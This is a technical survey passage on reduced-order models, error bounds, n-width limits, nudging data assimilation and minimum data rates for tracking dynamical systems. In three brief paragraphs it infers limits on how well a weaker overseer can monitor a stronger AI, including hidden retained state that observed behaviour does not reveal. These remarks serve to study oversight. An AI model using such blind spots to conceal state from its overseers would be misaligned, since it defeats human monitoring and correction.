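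Oscillators fall outside all of these guarantees. Two copies of a clock that start half a cycle apart stay half a cycle apart, so the system isn't contracting. *Model reduction by balanced truncation of dominant Lure systems* (Padoan, Forni and Sepulchre, 2020) studies linear systems with a single nonlinear element in a feedback loop. Its method keeps a few slow or growing modes of the linear part exactly and reduces the rest. If the reduction error is small enough, the full and reduced systems share a property that restricts their long-run behavior. With one slow or growing mode, every bounded trajectory of either system must settle to an equilibrium, though there may be several. With two, a steady oscillation is also possible. The result doesn't limit the distance between the two systems' trajectories.

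### How far the bounds overshoot

In *Time-series machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized dynamical systems*, Parish and Carlberg (2019) object that residual-based bounds are often orders of magnitude larger than the true error, that many grow exponentially, and that their constants are hard to compute. Ohlberger and Rave agree that certificates built up step by step perform badly over long times.

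*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) measures how much the certificate exceeds the true error for neural networks trained to satisfy differential equations. The same inequality applies to these networks because it doesn't depend on how the approximate solution was obtained. In a two-variable system that spirals outward, the true error at the end was 0.039 and the one-sided certificate gave 0.060. A certificate based on an ordinary Lipschitz constant gave 22.7, because that constant limits how much f can change in any direction and so counts rotation as if it drove states apart. In a stable 96-variable system with decay rates from 1 to 10,000, even the one-sided certificate was about 5,500 times the true error, though both were tiny.

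When a system drives every pair of states apart, Huseynov and colleagues can also calculate a *lower* bound on the error, which proves that the approximation is wrong by at least that much. For the outward spiral, this bound was 0.033. A positive bound usually requires a known initial error. If the approximation starts exactly right, their basic formula gives zero.

L can greatly overstate error growth in non-normal systems. In the earlier example, da/dt = −a + 100b and db/dt = −2b, both modes decay, yet L is about 48.5 because some states briefly move apart at that rate. For an initial error of 1, the bound at time 1 is about 10²¹, while the true error can't exceed about 23. Measuring a in units a hundred times larger changes L to −0.79 and lowers the bound on the error in a to 45. A certificate that is too loose to use can therefore become useful if someone finds a suitable change of units.

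In a chaotic system, no change of units makes L negative throughout the motion. In the Lorenz system, for example, L in the usual units is about 14 near the resting point at the origin. A certificate that used one constant for the whole region would therefore grow by a factor of more than a million per time unit, while actual small errors grow on average by a factor of about 2.5.

### Tighter bounds and learned estimates

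*Space-time formulations* treat the whole run as a single problem, with time as another dimension. The certificate is then the residual of the entire run divided by one stability constant, with no worst case added at every step. Ohlberger and Rave report tighter bounds from this approach, and Billaud-Friess and Nouy cite improvements for heat-like equations and for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. These bounds are still guarantees, but each depends on the particular class of equations. For general nonlinear systems, Billaud-Friess and Nouy keep the exponential bound, which they argue is still useful for deciding which full-model runs to add to the reduced model.

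Knowing what the reduction left out can also tighten the error bound. *Information Limits for Stable Reduction of Coupled Diffusion Systems* (2026) considers a reduced model that drops fast-fading patterns from one of two interacting quantities. These patterns shrink before they can affect the other quantity, but the standard residual bound doesn't account for this. If they fade at a rate of at least λ and influence the other quantity with strength at most η, the paper's bound is at most η/λ times the standard one. With η = 1 and λ = 10, it is at least ten times tighter.

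Learned estimates predict the likely error instead of bounding the worst case. Parish and Carlberg train models to predict the error at each moment from samples of the residual. Because the error depends on both current and earlier residuals, they tested recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step. One type, the long short-term memory network, outperformed the other methods they tried and predicted errors much better than traditional approaches did. It also estimates the spread around its prediction. Huseynov and colleagues point out that statistical estimates like these depend on representative training data and generally don't provide a strict certificate.

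Chellappa, Feng and Benner (2023), in *Accurate error estimation for model reduction of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use learning for the narrower task of correcting for an unknown time-stepping formula. The residual in a computer simulation depends on this formula, which advances the state from one step to the next and which standard software often doesn't expose. They choose a simpler formula, learn its mismatch with the software's formula from a modest number of full-model runs, and use the result to correct the reduced model. They still need the full model's matrices.

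*Full-Order Safety for Nonlinear Reduced-Order MPC* (Pabon, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) gives both a strict guarantee and a fitted substitute for robot control. Its controller plans with a reduced model and computes two error limits along each plan. The first covers errors in the reduced variables, and the second covers the distance between the true state and the nearest state that the reduced model can represent. The two limits grow at rates that vary along the plan, and each can increase the other. The controller measures the reduced variables at every update, so it can reset the first limit but not the second. It never evaluates the full model while running.

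On a chain of 40 masses and springs, with 80 state variables, the required conditions held and the guarantee was strict. A controller that ignored the reduction error broke the displacement limit in 23 of 48 trials, while the certified controller never did. The certified controller's value for the control objective, where lower is better, was 35 percent higher than that of a safe controller using the full model. The value for an earlier certified method with constant worst-case rates was 149 percent higher. Treating the springs' nonlinearity as an outside disturbance left no feasible plan in any trial.

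The largest test used a simulated soft robot with 9,768 state variables, and the controller planned its motion using a model with only two. Without error limits, the controller predicted that the robot would clear a wall by 0.1 mm, but the robot went 13.4 mm into it. With the limits, the robot stayed at least 3.7 mm away. The full model was too large for Pabon and colleagues to calculate the growth rates from its equations, so they fitted the rates to errors recorded in ten earlier runs. They later refitted the rates to 202 runs with a 10 percent margin, and the errors stayed within the limits in all 14 test runs on new paths. These results are evidence that the fitted limits hold on similar tasks, but they aren't a proof. The researchers describe certifying equally tight bounds at that scale as an open problem.

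## Theorems on compression: behavior that no small linear model can represent

The soft robot's controller could not use measurements to reset its limit on the distance between the true state and the nearest state the reduced model can represent. That distance depends on which states the model can represent, and for some systems it is large for every small linear model.

### The Kolmogorov n-width

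Most reduced models describe a state as a weighted sum of n fixed patterns, with weights that change over time. In a building, one pattern might be the temperatures of all the layers on a typical winter morning. The possible sums form an n-dimensional linear space V, which is a line when n is 1 and a plane when n is 2.

Let S be the set of states that the full model reaches over the times, inputs and settings of interest. The *Kolmogorov n-width* of S is

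d_n(S) = min over V of [ max over s in S of ( min over v in V of |s − v| ) ]

For a given V, the innermost part is the error of the best approximation to each state, and the middle part is the largest of these errors. The outer part is the smallest that this worst error can be over all n-dimensional spaces. Ohlberger and Rave give an example in which S contains only the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best line through the origin runs diagonally between them and is 0.71 away from each, so d₁ is 0.71. A step-by-step search that builds its line from one of the points misses the other by 1.

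No method that uses n fixed patterns can have a worst-case error below d_n. This holds whether the patterns come from a search guided by certificates or from *proper orthogonal decomposition* (POD), which keeps the patterns that carry most of the energy in recorded runs. More data doesn't lower this limit. Hesthaven and colleagues stress that "linear" refers only to the weighted sum, so the limit still applies when the equations that govern the weights are nonlinear.

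### Where a few patterns are enough

The n-width falls quickly for the settled systems Kx = q of the previous section, where K is coercive and is a weighted sum of Q fixed matrices. Ohlberger and Rave published what they believed to be the first complete proof that

d_N ≤ C exp(−c N^(1/Q))

where C and c are positive constants. Coercivity makes the solution vary so smoothly with the Q weights that a power series describes it near any setting. The coefficients of the series are fixed patterns. Each further degree of the series at least halves the bound on the error, while the number of patterns up to degree m grows roughly as m^Q.

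The guarantee therefore weakens as Q rises. Lowering exp(−c N^(1/Q)) from a thousandth to a millionth takes 2^Q times as many patterns, or twice as many for Q = 1 and about a thousand times as many for Q = 10. If the ten weights all depend analytically (very smoothly) on just two settings, the exponent can use Q = 2 instead of Q = 10.

Engineers can get close to this optimum in practice. A search guided by certificates finds spaces whose errors fall at the same kind of rate. Solving the reduced equations in such a space then gives an error that is at most a fixed multiple of the best possible error in that space. This multiple is the ratio of K's largest stretching factor to its coercivity constant.

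### A moving step

Suppose hot water enters a cold pipe of length 1 at constant speed and doesn't mix with the cold water. At time t the temperature is 1 up to position t and 0 beyond it. The single number t determines the whole state, yet d_N is at least a constant divided by √N.

We can see why by cutting the pipe into 2N equal strips and taking, for each strip, the function that equals 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. These functions don't overlap, so they are perpendicular to each other, and each has length 1/√(2N). Each function is the state of the pipe with the front at the strip's far end minus the state with the front at its near end.

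If we rescale the 2N strip functions to length 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto any N-dimensional space V add up to at most N, so at least one projection has squared length ½ or less. At its original size, that strip function lies at least √½ × 1/√(2N) = 1/(2√N) away from V.

If V contains approximations within ε of both states that define this strip, then the difference between those approximations is also in V and is within 2ε of the strip function. So 2ε is at least 1/(2√N), and the worst error over all states is at least 1/(4√N).

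*Decay of the Kolmogorov N-width for Wave Problems* (Greif and Urban, 2019) applies this argument to the wave equation, where a jump splits into two fronts that travel in opposite directions. Ohlberger and Rave give the same rate for the moving step, but with a constant of ½ instead of ¼. Their constant is slightly too high, because N cosine patterns bring the worst error down to about 0.45/√N. Their proof treats the strip functions as states, when they are only differences between states.

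The average error is hardly better than the worst case here. Even if we choose the N patterns that minimize the mean squared error over all positions of the front, the root-mean-square error is about 0.32/√N. An error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 patterns, and an error of 0.001 about 100,000.

Treating each whole run as a single state, as space-time certificates do, does not help if the water's speed is uncertain. Ohlberger and Rave find the same rate in that case, and *Transformed snapshot interpolation* (2015) also proves a lower bound for it. Switching between small spaces reduces the computation at each step, but together the spaces still need a number of patterns proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε.

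How fast the width falls depends on how we measure error. Rim and Welper (2023), in *Performance bounds for Reduced Order Models with Application to Parametric Transport*, note that the width falls as 1/n when error is the average absolute difference. A front that is 0.01 out of place has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 but an average absolute error of 0.01.

### Twenty patterns or 150

Hesthaven and colleagues compare the two kinds of system, using 1,024 unknowns and 401 recorded states for each. The first is a cold rod that is heated evenly along its length while its ends stay at zero. Twenty patterns reproduce its recorded states to double precision, about 16 significant digits. The second is a narrow bell-shaped bump that travels from position 0.1 to 0.9 without changing shape, and it needs at least 150 patterns for the same precision.

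The bump's states form a one-dimensional curve, since its position determines everything else. The curve bends so strongly that no small linear space stays close to all of it. Fixed patterns can imitate motion only by fading the bump out at its old position and in at its new one. A bump half as wide would need roughly twice as many patterns.

The bump is smooth, so the 1/√n theorem for a step doesn't apply to it directly. Hesthaven and colleagues cite a proof that the widths fall faster for smoother starting profiles, but Greif and Urban point out that decay can also be slow without a true jump. Both can be true if a steep but smooth front behaves like a step until the patterns are fine enough to resolve its slope. The counts of 20 and 150 describe only the recorded states and are not guaranteed to hold for others.

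The n-width can fall quickly or slowly for the same equation. *Adaptive and hybrid reduced order models to mitigate Kolmogorov barrier* (2025) studies particles that travel and scatter through a material. Where scattering and absorption are weak, the particles mostly move in straight lines, and the n-width may fall slowly.

### An exact result for linear control systems

For most systems, mathematicians can only bound the n-width. Unger and Gugercin (2018), in *Kolmogorov n-widths for linear dynamical systems*, prove an exact formula for stable linear systems with inputs and outputs:

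d_n(F) = σₙ₊₁

Here F is the set of all future outputs that past inputs of size 1 or less can produce, and σₙ₊₁ is a Hankel singular value.

The theorem needs the limit on the input's size because doubling an input doubles the output and the error. Without the limit, the width would be either zero or infinite. Unger and Gugercin point out that an earlier published version of the theorem left out this limit and so could not be true.

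If A, B and C depend on a setting, one fixed space has to work for every value of that setting, so the width is at least the largest σₙ₊₁ at any single value. Patterns that change with the setting can give a smaller error.

### Letting the patterns move

The reply to the 1/√n theorem is to give up fixed patterns. Let q₀ be a step at position zero, and describe the water in the pipe as

q(x) = β q₀(x − α)

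The two numbers α = t and β = 1 reproduce every state exactly. This is a *nonlinear parametrization* because the state depends nonlinearly on α. Others use products of the weights or a neural network that turns a few numbers into a full state.

Another approach changes how we describe the state. *Reduced Order Modeling of One-Dimensional Conservative PDEs via the Cumulative Distribution Transform* (2026) uses a transform based on accumulated mass. For example, we can describe a bump by the positions at which 10 percent of its mass has accumulated, then 20 percent, and so on. Moving the bump adds the same distance to every position, so the traveling bump follows a straight line in this description. Some equations become exactly finite-dimensional under the transform, and the paper returns to n-widths and POD for the rest.

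*Model order reduction via Lie groups* (Wotte, Buchfink and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known state and applies a small family of motions to it, such as shifts, rotations and stretches. The method reconstructed the liver's movement during breathing from edges in MRI scans with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy. Training took minutes on a mobile workstation instead of hours on a computing cluster.

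### What moving patterns give up

Every state has exactly one nearest point in a linear space, and multiplying the state by a fixed matrix gives that point. The error is perpendicular to the space, and many proofs that a reduced model is stable depend on this. No fixed matrix does the same for a curved set, where a state may have more than one nearest point. For example, the center of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle. Hesthaven and colleagues explain that the usual ways of deriving the reduced equations, and many of the stability proofs, therefore don't apply to curved sets without changes.

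Curved sets also make it harder to compute results in advance. If the output is a weighted average of the state, an engineer can calculate each fixed pattern's contribution once and store it, but the contributions change when the patterns move. Each time step may also become an optimization problem, so reducing the number of unknowns doesn't guarantee a faster model. *Adaptive and hybrid reduced order models to mitigate Kolmogorov barrier* notes that nonlinear reduced models also typically take more computation to build. The paper's method combines a neural network with linear approximations that change from one time interval to the next.

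Hesthaven and colleagues call rigorous, efficient error estimation mature for linear reduced models but in its early stages for nonlinear ones. One difficulty is evaluating the residual without much computation. Engineers can guarantee the accuracy of the final result by combining a nonlinear reduced model with occasional runs of the full model, but those runs take extra computation.

A nonlinear description also has to be stable, meaning that a small change in the state changes the numbers describing it only slightly, and vice versa. Otherwise, one number could encode any two by alternating their digits, but 0.4999 and 0.5000 would then get very different codes. *Stable widths* measure the best error among descriptions that limit such jumps. *Sensing numbers* measure the best error when the n numbers must also be linear measurements of the state, though the reconstruction may be nonlinear.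 For the pipe, one measurement is enough, because the average temperature equals the position of the front.

### Few numbers do not make a small model

Rim and Welper show that even stable widths can be misleading. If a problem has D adjustable parameters, the full solver can reconstruct the solution from those D numbers. For many transport problems this reconstruction is stable in both directions, so the nonlinear width is zero once n reaches D, even though using the full solver saves no computation. Wotte and colleagues find the same for their motions. If they allow any motion at all, the elapsed time alone is enough to reproduce every trajectory exactly, because the motion can be the full model itself.

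If this carries over to AI oversight, which is an inference, counting the linear directions that a stronger AI's internal states occupy would not show whether a small overseer could follow it. The count could be large even if the states have a simple curved structure. A description with few numbers might also be useless to the overseer if decoding it takes as much computation as running the stronger AI.

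To get a more informative limit, Rim and Welper consider the whole chain from equation to quantity of interest. A slow preparatory step receives an equation from a declared class and stores n numbers. A fast step then uses only those numbers to give the quantity of interest for every parameter setting, and it may not magnify differences between stored numbers beyond a fixed factor. They prove that for a class of transport equations, apart from logarithmic factors, the worst error cannot fall faster than n^(−a), where

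a = (s_in + s_out + d − 1) / max(D/s_flow, d − 2)

The three s values are the numbers of bounded derivatives of the incoming profile, the output's weighting and the flow. The number of dimensions is d, and in this formula the problem has D + d − 2 parameters.

When d = 3 and every s equals 1, setting D = 2 gives a = 2, and halving the error could require as little as 1.4 times as many stored numbers. With D = 10, a falls to 0.4, and halving the error takes at least 5.7 times as many once n is large. If the flow has five bounded derivatives instead of one, a returns to 2. These limits apply to neural networks as well as to fixed patterns, as long as the fast step meets the stability condition. They aren't sharp, since the best upper bounds that Rim and Welper give fall more slowly.

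The formula also shows that a smoother output can make up for a rougher input. The temperature at one point in the pipe jumps when the front arrives, while the average temperature over a meter of pipe changes gradually. Rim and Welper conclude that errors can fall rapidly with n only if the incoming profile or the quantity of interest is smooth.

### When no small model works

Moving patterns help with the traveling bump because one number determines its state. Suppose instead that the temperature at the pipe's inlet varies arbitrarily, and that water takes one time unit to reach the outlet. Outlet readings over the next time unit will repeat the inlet temperatures from the last one, so the pipe stores that whole history. If past inputs have size at most 1, the n-width of the pipe's future readings is 1 for every n.

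Nonlinearity does not help in this case. Suppose a tracker stores n numbers that depend continuously on the inlet's history. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some history of size 1 and its opposite must give the same n numbers. The tracker then predicts the same outlet readings for both, although the true readings differ by 2. Its prediction is therefore wrong by at least 1 for at least one of the two histories, which is no better than always predicting zero.

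The same argument works for any stable linear system if we use the past inputs that correspond to its n + 1 largest Hankel values. Therefore no tracker, linear or nonlinear, with n continuously varying numbers can predict every future output from past inputs of size 1 with an error below σₙ₊₁.

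## Theorems on tracking with observations: error floors and minimum data rates

The limits on compression apply to a tracker that has to predict from what it has already stored. Fresh readings from the full system can remove errors as fast as the dynamics create them. If a system drives states apart, the error bound for a model running without readings grows exponentially. With good enough readings, the same model's error bound can stay near a fixed level, the *error floor*, for as long as the readings continue.

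### Correcting errors faster than they grow

Suppose the gap between two states of a system grows exponentially at rate 1, and the tracker's equation is wrong by a constant 0.1. If the tracker starts from the correct state and runs without observations, its error reaches about 2,200 after ten time units.

Now let the tracker read the true state continuously and correct its estimate at a rate of 11 times the gap. The error e then obeys

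de/dt = e + 0.1 − 11e = −10e + 0.1

The error e settles at 0.1/10 = 0.01. Even if e starts at 1, it comes within 0.0001 of this floor after one time unit. In general, the floor is r/(μ − L), where r is the model error, μ is the correction strength and L is the growth rate, provided that μ is larger than L. With μ = 0.5, the error would still grow, but more slowly than without correction.

Real readings contain noise, and the correction multiplies that noise by μ too, so the largest possible μ may not be the best choice even though the formula seems to favor it. If the noise, averaged over one time unit, has a standard deviation of 0.01, the long-run errors are as follows.

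| Correction strength μ | Error from the model | Typical error from noise | Root-mean-square total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 101 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

A weak correction leaves most of the model's error in place, while a very strong one makes the tracker copy the noise. The best strength here is between 8 and 9. With a perfect model it would be 2, because the tracker could then average the noise over a longer time.

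### How partial readings can fix the whole state

So far the tracker has read the whole state, but most instruments measure only part of one. Weather forecasters, for example, have readings from scattered stations. Forecasters used to insert such readings directly into the model's equations, which is awkward because the equations also need the slopes between stations. Azouani, Olson and Titi (2013), in *Continuous Data Assimilation Using General Interpolant Observables*, add a correction term instead:

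dv/dt = F(v) − μ(I_h v − I_h u)

As before, u is the true state and v the estimate. I_h gives a coarse approximation of a state from measurements spaced a distance h apart. The nudging uses the exact equations F, so the tracker lacks only the starting state and the detail between measurements.

The Lorenz system shows how a tracker can recover quantities that it never measures. Titi and Victor (2024), in *On the inadequacy of nudging data assimilation algorithms for non-dissipative systems*, write it as

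dx/dt = −10x + 10y
dy/dt = −10x − y − xz
dz/dt = −bz + xy − 38b

where b is usually 8/3. Suppose the tracker receives the true x at every moment and computes y and z itself. Its errors in those two variables obey

de_y/dt = −e_y − x e_z,  de_z/dt = −b e_z + x e_y

The terms containing x transfer error between the two variables but cancel in the growth rate of e_y² + e_z², leaving only the damping terms. The combined error therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), even though two separate copies of this chaotic system would drift apart. This convergence of two systems that share a signal is called *synchronization*.

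A tracker that reads only z can't distinguish a solution from the one obtained by reversing the signs of x and y, because both have the same z. For this reason, *Asymptotic approximation of sensitivities in finite dimensional continuous data assimilation* (Newey and Whitehead, 2026) excludes the case where only z is observed.

A fluid has infinitely many variables, but viscosity quickly damps its finest swirls, so they persist only if larger motions keep recreating them. In 1967 Foias and Prodi introduced *determining modes* for two-dimensional flow. These are a finite set of large-scale wave patterns such that any two solutions that come to agree on them eventually agree on everything. Because the influence of the unknown starting detail fades, the whole history of the large scales determines the fine detail, though a single snapshot does not.

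Azouani and colleagues prove how close together the measurements must be in a two-dimensional viscous fluid. Let G be the Grashof number, which compares the force driving the fluid with its viscosity, and let λ₁ be a constant that depends on the size and shape of the region. From any allowed starting estimate, nudging with a suitable μ converges exponentially to the true flow if

1/h² ≥ c λ₁ G (1 + log(1 + G))

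when the region has periodic edges, meaning that whatever leaves one side re-enters at the opposite side. For a region with solid walls, the condition is 1/h² ≥ c λ₁ G². The constant c differs between the two cases. Since 1/h² is proportional to the number of sensors, doubling the force takes slightly more than twice as many sensors in the periodic case and four times as many with walls. The readings can be large-scale wave modes or averages over small squares. In the periodic case, the theorem also covers measurements at single points.

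The correction also acts between sensors, where it can create false detail. Viscosity has to remove this detail, so the theory requires μh² below a fixed multiple of the viscosity. If the sensors are too far apart, no correction is both strong enough to control the growth of errors and weak enough to meet this condition.

### A learned model and its error floor

Li and Sanz-Alonso drop the assumption that the tracker knows the equations. Their true system has finitely many variables and the form

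du/dt = f − νAu − N(u)

where f is a constant force, νA is damping and N is the nonlinear part. They make four assumptions:

- A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so it damps every pattern.
- At large amplitudes the system loses energy faster than it gains it, so every trajectory ends up in a bounded region.
- Inside that region, N drives two states apart at a rate of at most C.
- The part of a state z that the readings miss has a length of at most c₀h√(zᵀAz).

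The learned model has to be accurate only in the region where the true and estimated states end up. Farther out, Li and Sanz-Alonso blend it into a simple system with damping stronger than the correction, which keeps the tracker's estimate from growing without bound.

Let δ be the model's largest error in the region. Let ℓ limit how quickly that error changes from one state to another. The theorem requires

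μ > 2(C + ℓ)  and  μc₀²h² < ν

If both hold, then once the two trajectories are in the region, the squared distance between them falls exponentially at rate γ = μ − 2(C + ℓ), down to a level of at most

δ² / (λ₁ (ν − μc₀²h²/2) γ)

where λ₁ is now the smallest eigenvalue of A. The bound on the distance itself is proportional to δ, so halving the model's error halves the floor. Increasing μ raises γ but lowers the other bracket. Within the range that the theorem allows, the first effect is always larger, so without noise a stronger correction lowers the bound. Widely spaced measurements reduce the largest μ allowed.

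ℓ appears because a model can have nearly correct values everywhere but the wrong slopes, and so drive states apart too fast. The first of Park and colleagues' two Lorenz networks had a related problem.

Under the two conditions together, the instruments can safely miss only patterns that die out quickly by themselves, such as the finest swirls in a viscous fluid. If the instruments miss a pattern completely, the measurement assumption and the second condition imply that νA damps it at a rate above μ, and therefore at more than twice C.

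Noise in the readings adds a term proportional to μ²/γ to the bound on the mean squared error. The proof then needs assumptions about the learned model at every state, because random noise can carry the tracker out of any bounded region.

Li and Sanz-Alonso also calculate how much training data is enough. If a known list of functions can express the true equations exactly, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples. For a neural network that learns the system's motion over a short time step, halving the error takes at least 16 times as many. The network's examples must also include derivatives of that motion, up to order 22 for a system of 40 variables. These amounts are enough for the proof, but a tracker may need much less in practice.

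### Forty variables tracking forty

Li and Sanz-Alonso tested the method on the Lorenz-96 system, a standard test model in weather research. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring:

duᵢ/dt = (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ₋₂)uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ + 8

The first learned model was built from 121 functions that included every term in the true equations, and was fitted to about 7,000 noisy examples. The second was a general neural network, four layers deep and 512 units wide. It learned the system's motion over 0.05 time units, using first derivatives but none of the higher derivatives in the theorem.

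| Learned model | Wave modes observed | Energy in the unobserved modes | μ without noise | μ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 known functions | 30 of 40 | 9% | 25 | 20 |
| Neural network | 36 of 40 | 3% | 80 | 40 |

Both models followed the truth only with nudging, whether or not the readings were noisy. The neural network had a visibly higher error floor, and more training data generally lowered the error for both models. The researchers chose μ by trying four values on a single run. For both models, the best value was lower with noise, as in the one-variable example. Without noise, the best value was the highest they tried, so a stronger correction might have done better.

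Taken literally, the theorem doesn't cover these tests. The system damps every pattern at rate 1, and C must be greater than 1 because the system is chaotic. The conditions would therefore require every pattern to be at least partly observed, but the tests left ten modes unobserved in one case and four in the other. The results are good evidence that nudging works even when the proof's conditions aren't met, at least for this system over the five or six time units of the main comparisons.

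Both learned models had 40 variables, as many as the true system. In nudging theorems, the tracker has less accurate equations or receives readings of only part of the state, but it usually simulates as many variables as the system it follows. A smaller tracker, like the soft robot's controller, would also have an error that readings can't remove, because it can't represent every state.

Turbulence models come closer to the case of a weaker tracker. In *Data Assimilation in Large Eddy Simulation*, Larios, Pakzad and White (2025) used data from the full fluid equations to nudge a model that replaces the smallest swirls with extra viscosity. They prove that in two dimensions the error falls exponentially to a floor proportional to the square root of the extra viscosity coefficient. Simulations of flow between two cylinders matched this prediction, but the tracker used the same grid and time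 step as the reference simulation.

In a three-dimensional test on a grid of 256³ points, the tracker received 2,968 large-scale modes, about 0.49 percent of the active ones. It reproduced the flow's vorticity, or local spin, with relative errors of up to about 0.0013, concentrated where the fluid spun fastest. Larios and colleagues also gave the tracker ten times the true viscosity, which makes the flow smooth enough for a grid with one sixty-fourth as many points. Even this tracker did better than the turbulence model running without data. So a tracker can follow a dissipative system closely from very little data, provided that it can compute the rest.

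Error floors also appear in large practical models. Newey and Whitehead describe ocean simulations with realistic coastlines in which nudging reduced the error quickly at first, but the error then leveled off at a floor that depended on the model.

A tracker can sometimes lower its error floor by using the readings to estimate its model error. In the one-variable example, the estimate settles 0.01 away from the readings. Multiplying that gap by μ − L = 10 gives the model error, 0.1, which the tracker can subtract from its equation. Newey and Whitehead prove that a related method can find unknown parameters in systems with finitely many variables. The model must have the right form, the correction must be strong, and the unknown parameters must act directly on the measured quantities. The parameters must also affect the readings enough for the tracker to tell different values apart.

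### When hidden differences never fade

All these results depend on dissipation, the loss of energy that makes hidden differences fade. Titi and Victor remove the damping from z alone in the Lorenz system by setting b to zero. If the tracker receives both x and y exactly, the error in z obeys de_z/dt = −b e_z. This error shrinks exponentially when b = 8/3 but never changes when b = 0.

The simulations used nudging with μ = 10 and a starting error of 10 in each variable. With b = 8/3, all three errors fell to about 10⁻¹². With b = 0, the errors in x and y still vanished, but the error in z stayed near 10, and comparing only x and y would not have revealed it.

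For some wave and fluid equations, no tracking method can succeed with a fixed number of large-scale readings, because infinitely many solutions produce identical readings. Titi and Victor prove this for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow channels, and for two-dimensional flow without viscosity.

Symmetry explains how this can happen. A wave pattern that repeats ten times around a periodic domain keeps doing so as it evolves, so apart from its average it contains only modes 10, 20, 30 and so on. Measurements of the average and the first nine modes are therefore the same for all such patterns with the same average. Without damping, these patterns never die out. When Titi and Victor added damping and a driving force to the Korteweg–de Vries equation, nudging recovered the true solutions in their test cases.

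Modelers often add a little artificial diffusion to keep a simulation stable. Titi and Victor point out that this diffusion can make the model dissipative when the original system is not. A tracker that synchronizes with the model may therefore fail to synchronize with the original system.

If this carries over to AI oversight, which is an inference, an overseer would have the most trouble tracking things that a stronger AI retains indefinitely but that don't affect the behavior the overseer watches. The overseer could predict all of that behavior correctly and still be wrong about what the AI retains.

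### How many bits a tracker needs

The nudging theorems assume that readings arrive continuously, with or without noise. A digital channel delivers only a limited number of bits per second, which sets a separate limit on tracking.

The *doubling map* is the simplest example. At each step, it doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. In binary, 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, so each step deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest left. If a tracker has only the first ten binary digits of the starting number, it has no information about the state after ten steps. To stay as accurate as it was at the start, it needs one new digit per step.

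Suppose the tracker knows that the state lies in an interval of width w, and a sender who sees the true state transmits R bits per step. The map doubles the width, and the message then picks out one of 2^R equal parts. Each step therefore multiplies the uncertainty by

2 × 2^(−R) = 2^(1−R)

At one bit per step, the uncertainty stays the same, and at two bits per step, it halves each step. At one bit every two steps, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step. At that rate, a tracker that starts with an uncertainty of 0.001 loses the state after about 20 steps, compared with 10 if it receives nothing.

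*Topological entropy* extends this calculation to other systems. Let s(T, ε) be the smallest number of paths such that every possible trajectory stays within ε of at least one of them for T steps. The topological entropy is the long-run growth rate of this number for very small ε:

h = lim as ε → 0 of [ lim sup as T → ∞ of (1/T) log₂ s(T, ε) ]

For the doubling map, s is roughly 2^T/ε, so h is one bit per step.

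The lower limit on the data rate follows from a counting argument. In T steps, a channel with R bits per step can deliver at most 2^(RT) different messages, so the tracker can produce at most 2^(RT) different estimated paths. If R is less than h, then for small enough ε there are arbitrarily long periods over which 2^(RT) is less than s(T, ε), and at least one true trajectory ends up farther than ε from its estimate. Therefore, no tracker can follow every trajectory of a system to arbitrary accuracy through a channel slower than the system's topological entropy. The proof puts no limit on the tracker's memory or computing power, so a more capable tracker faces the same minimum. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which concerns regulation, rests on a similar argument.

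For linear systems, the corresponding result is the *data-rate theorem*. Kawan (2018), in *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*, summarizes it as a critical channel capacity equal to the sum of the unstable eigenvalues. In continuous time, this is the sum of the growth rates of all the growing modes, divided by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to convert it to bits. A system whose only growing modes have rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 needs about 1.44 bits per time unit, no matter how many decaying modes it has.

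These minimums are for a tracker that has the exact equations. If its version of the doubling map can be wrong by up to r at each step, it has to widen its interval by 2r before each message, and the width settles at 2r/(2^R − 2). This equals r at two bits per step and r/3 at three. As with nudging, the floor depends on the model's error and on how far the correction exceeds the minimum.

Applying the data-rate limit to AI oversight is again an inference. If it carries over, an overseer would have to receive information about a stronger AI at least as fast as the AI's behavior generates new possibilities. Making the overseer more capable would not lower that rate, and a larger AI would not necessarily have a higher one. The limit applies to tracking the whole state to arbitrary accuracy, so an overseer that only needs a yes-or-no verdict might need far fewer bits.

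### Keeping the error small as well as bounded

Some applications require the error to shrink over time. Liberzon and Mitra introduced *estimation entropy*, the lowest data rate at which the error can stay below ε·e^(−αt) for a chosen rate α. At α = 0 it equals topological entropy. Kawan gives the example dx/dt = −x, in which errors shrink at rate 1 without any data. For the error to shrink at rate 2, the tracker needs about 1.44 bits per time unit, even though the system is stable.

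Topological entropy has another weakness as a guide to the data rate. Kawan explains that Matveev and Pogromsky studied three tracking goals of increasing strength, and that topological entropy is the critical rate only for the weakest. That goal is to keep the error below any chosen level, provided the starting error is small enough, which may mean far smaller than the chosen level.

In the system dx/dt = x − x³, with starting states between −1 and 1, every state except 0 eventually settles near 1 or −1. After that the tracker needs almost no data, so the topological entropy is zero and, in principle, even a very slow channel is enough. But a state that starts a millionth away from 0 stays close to 0 for about 14 time units, and during that time any error grows by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit. If the channel sends one bit every ten time units, the error can grow about 22,000-fold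 between bits. To stay within 0.01 of the true state at that data rate, the tracker might have to know the starting state to dozens of decimal places.

Matveev and Pogromsky later introduced *restoration entropy* for the two stronger goals. One is that the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the starting error, and the other is that it also shrinks exponentially. After a time T, all the states that began within a small distance d of some state occupy a region that can be covered by balls of radius d. Restoration entropy is the growth rate of the number of balls needed over long times, for very small d and the worst choice of starting state. It is therefore the rate at which a tracker must receive bits to restore its original accuracy wherever the system is.

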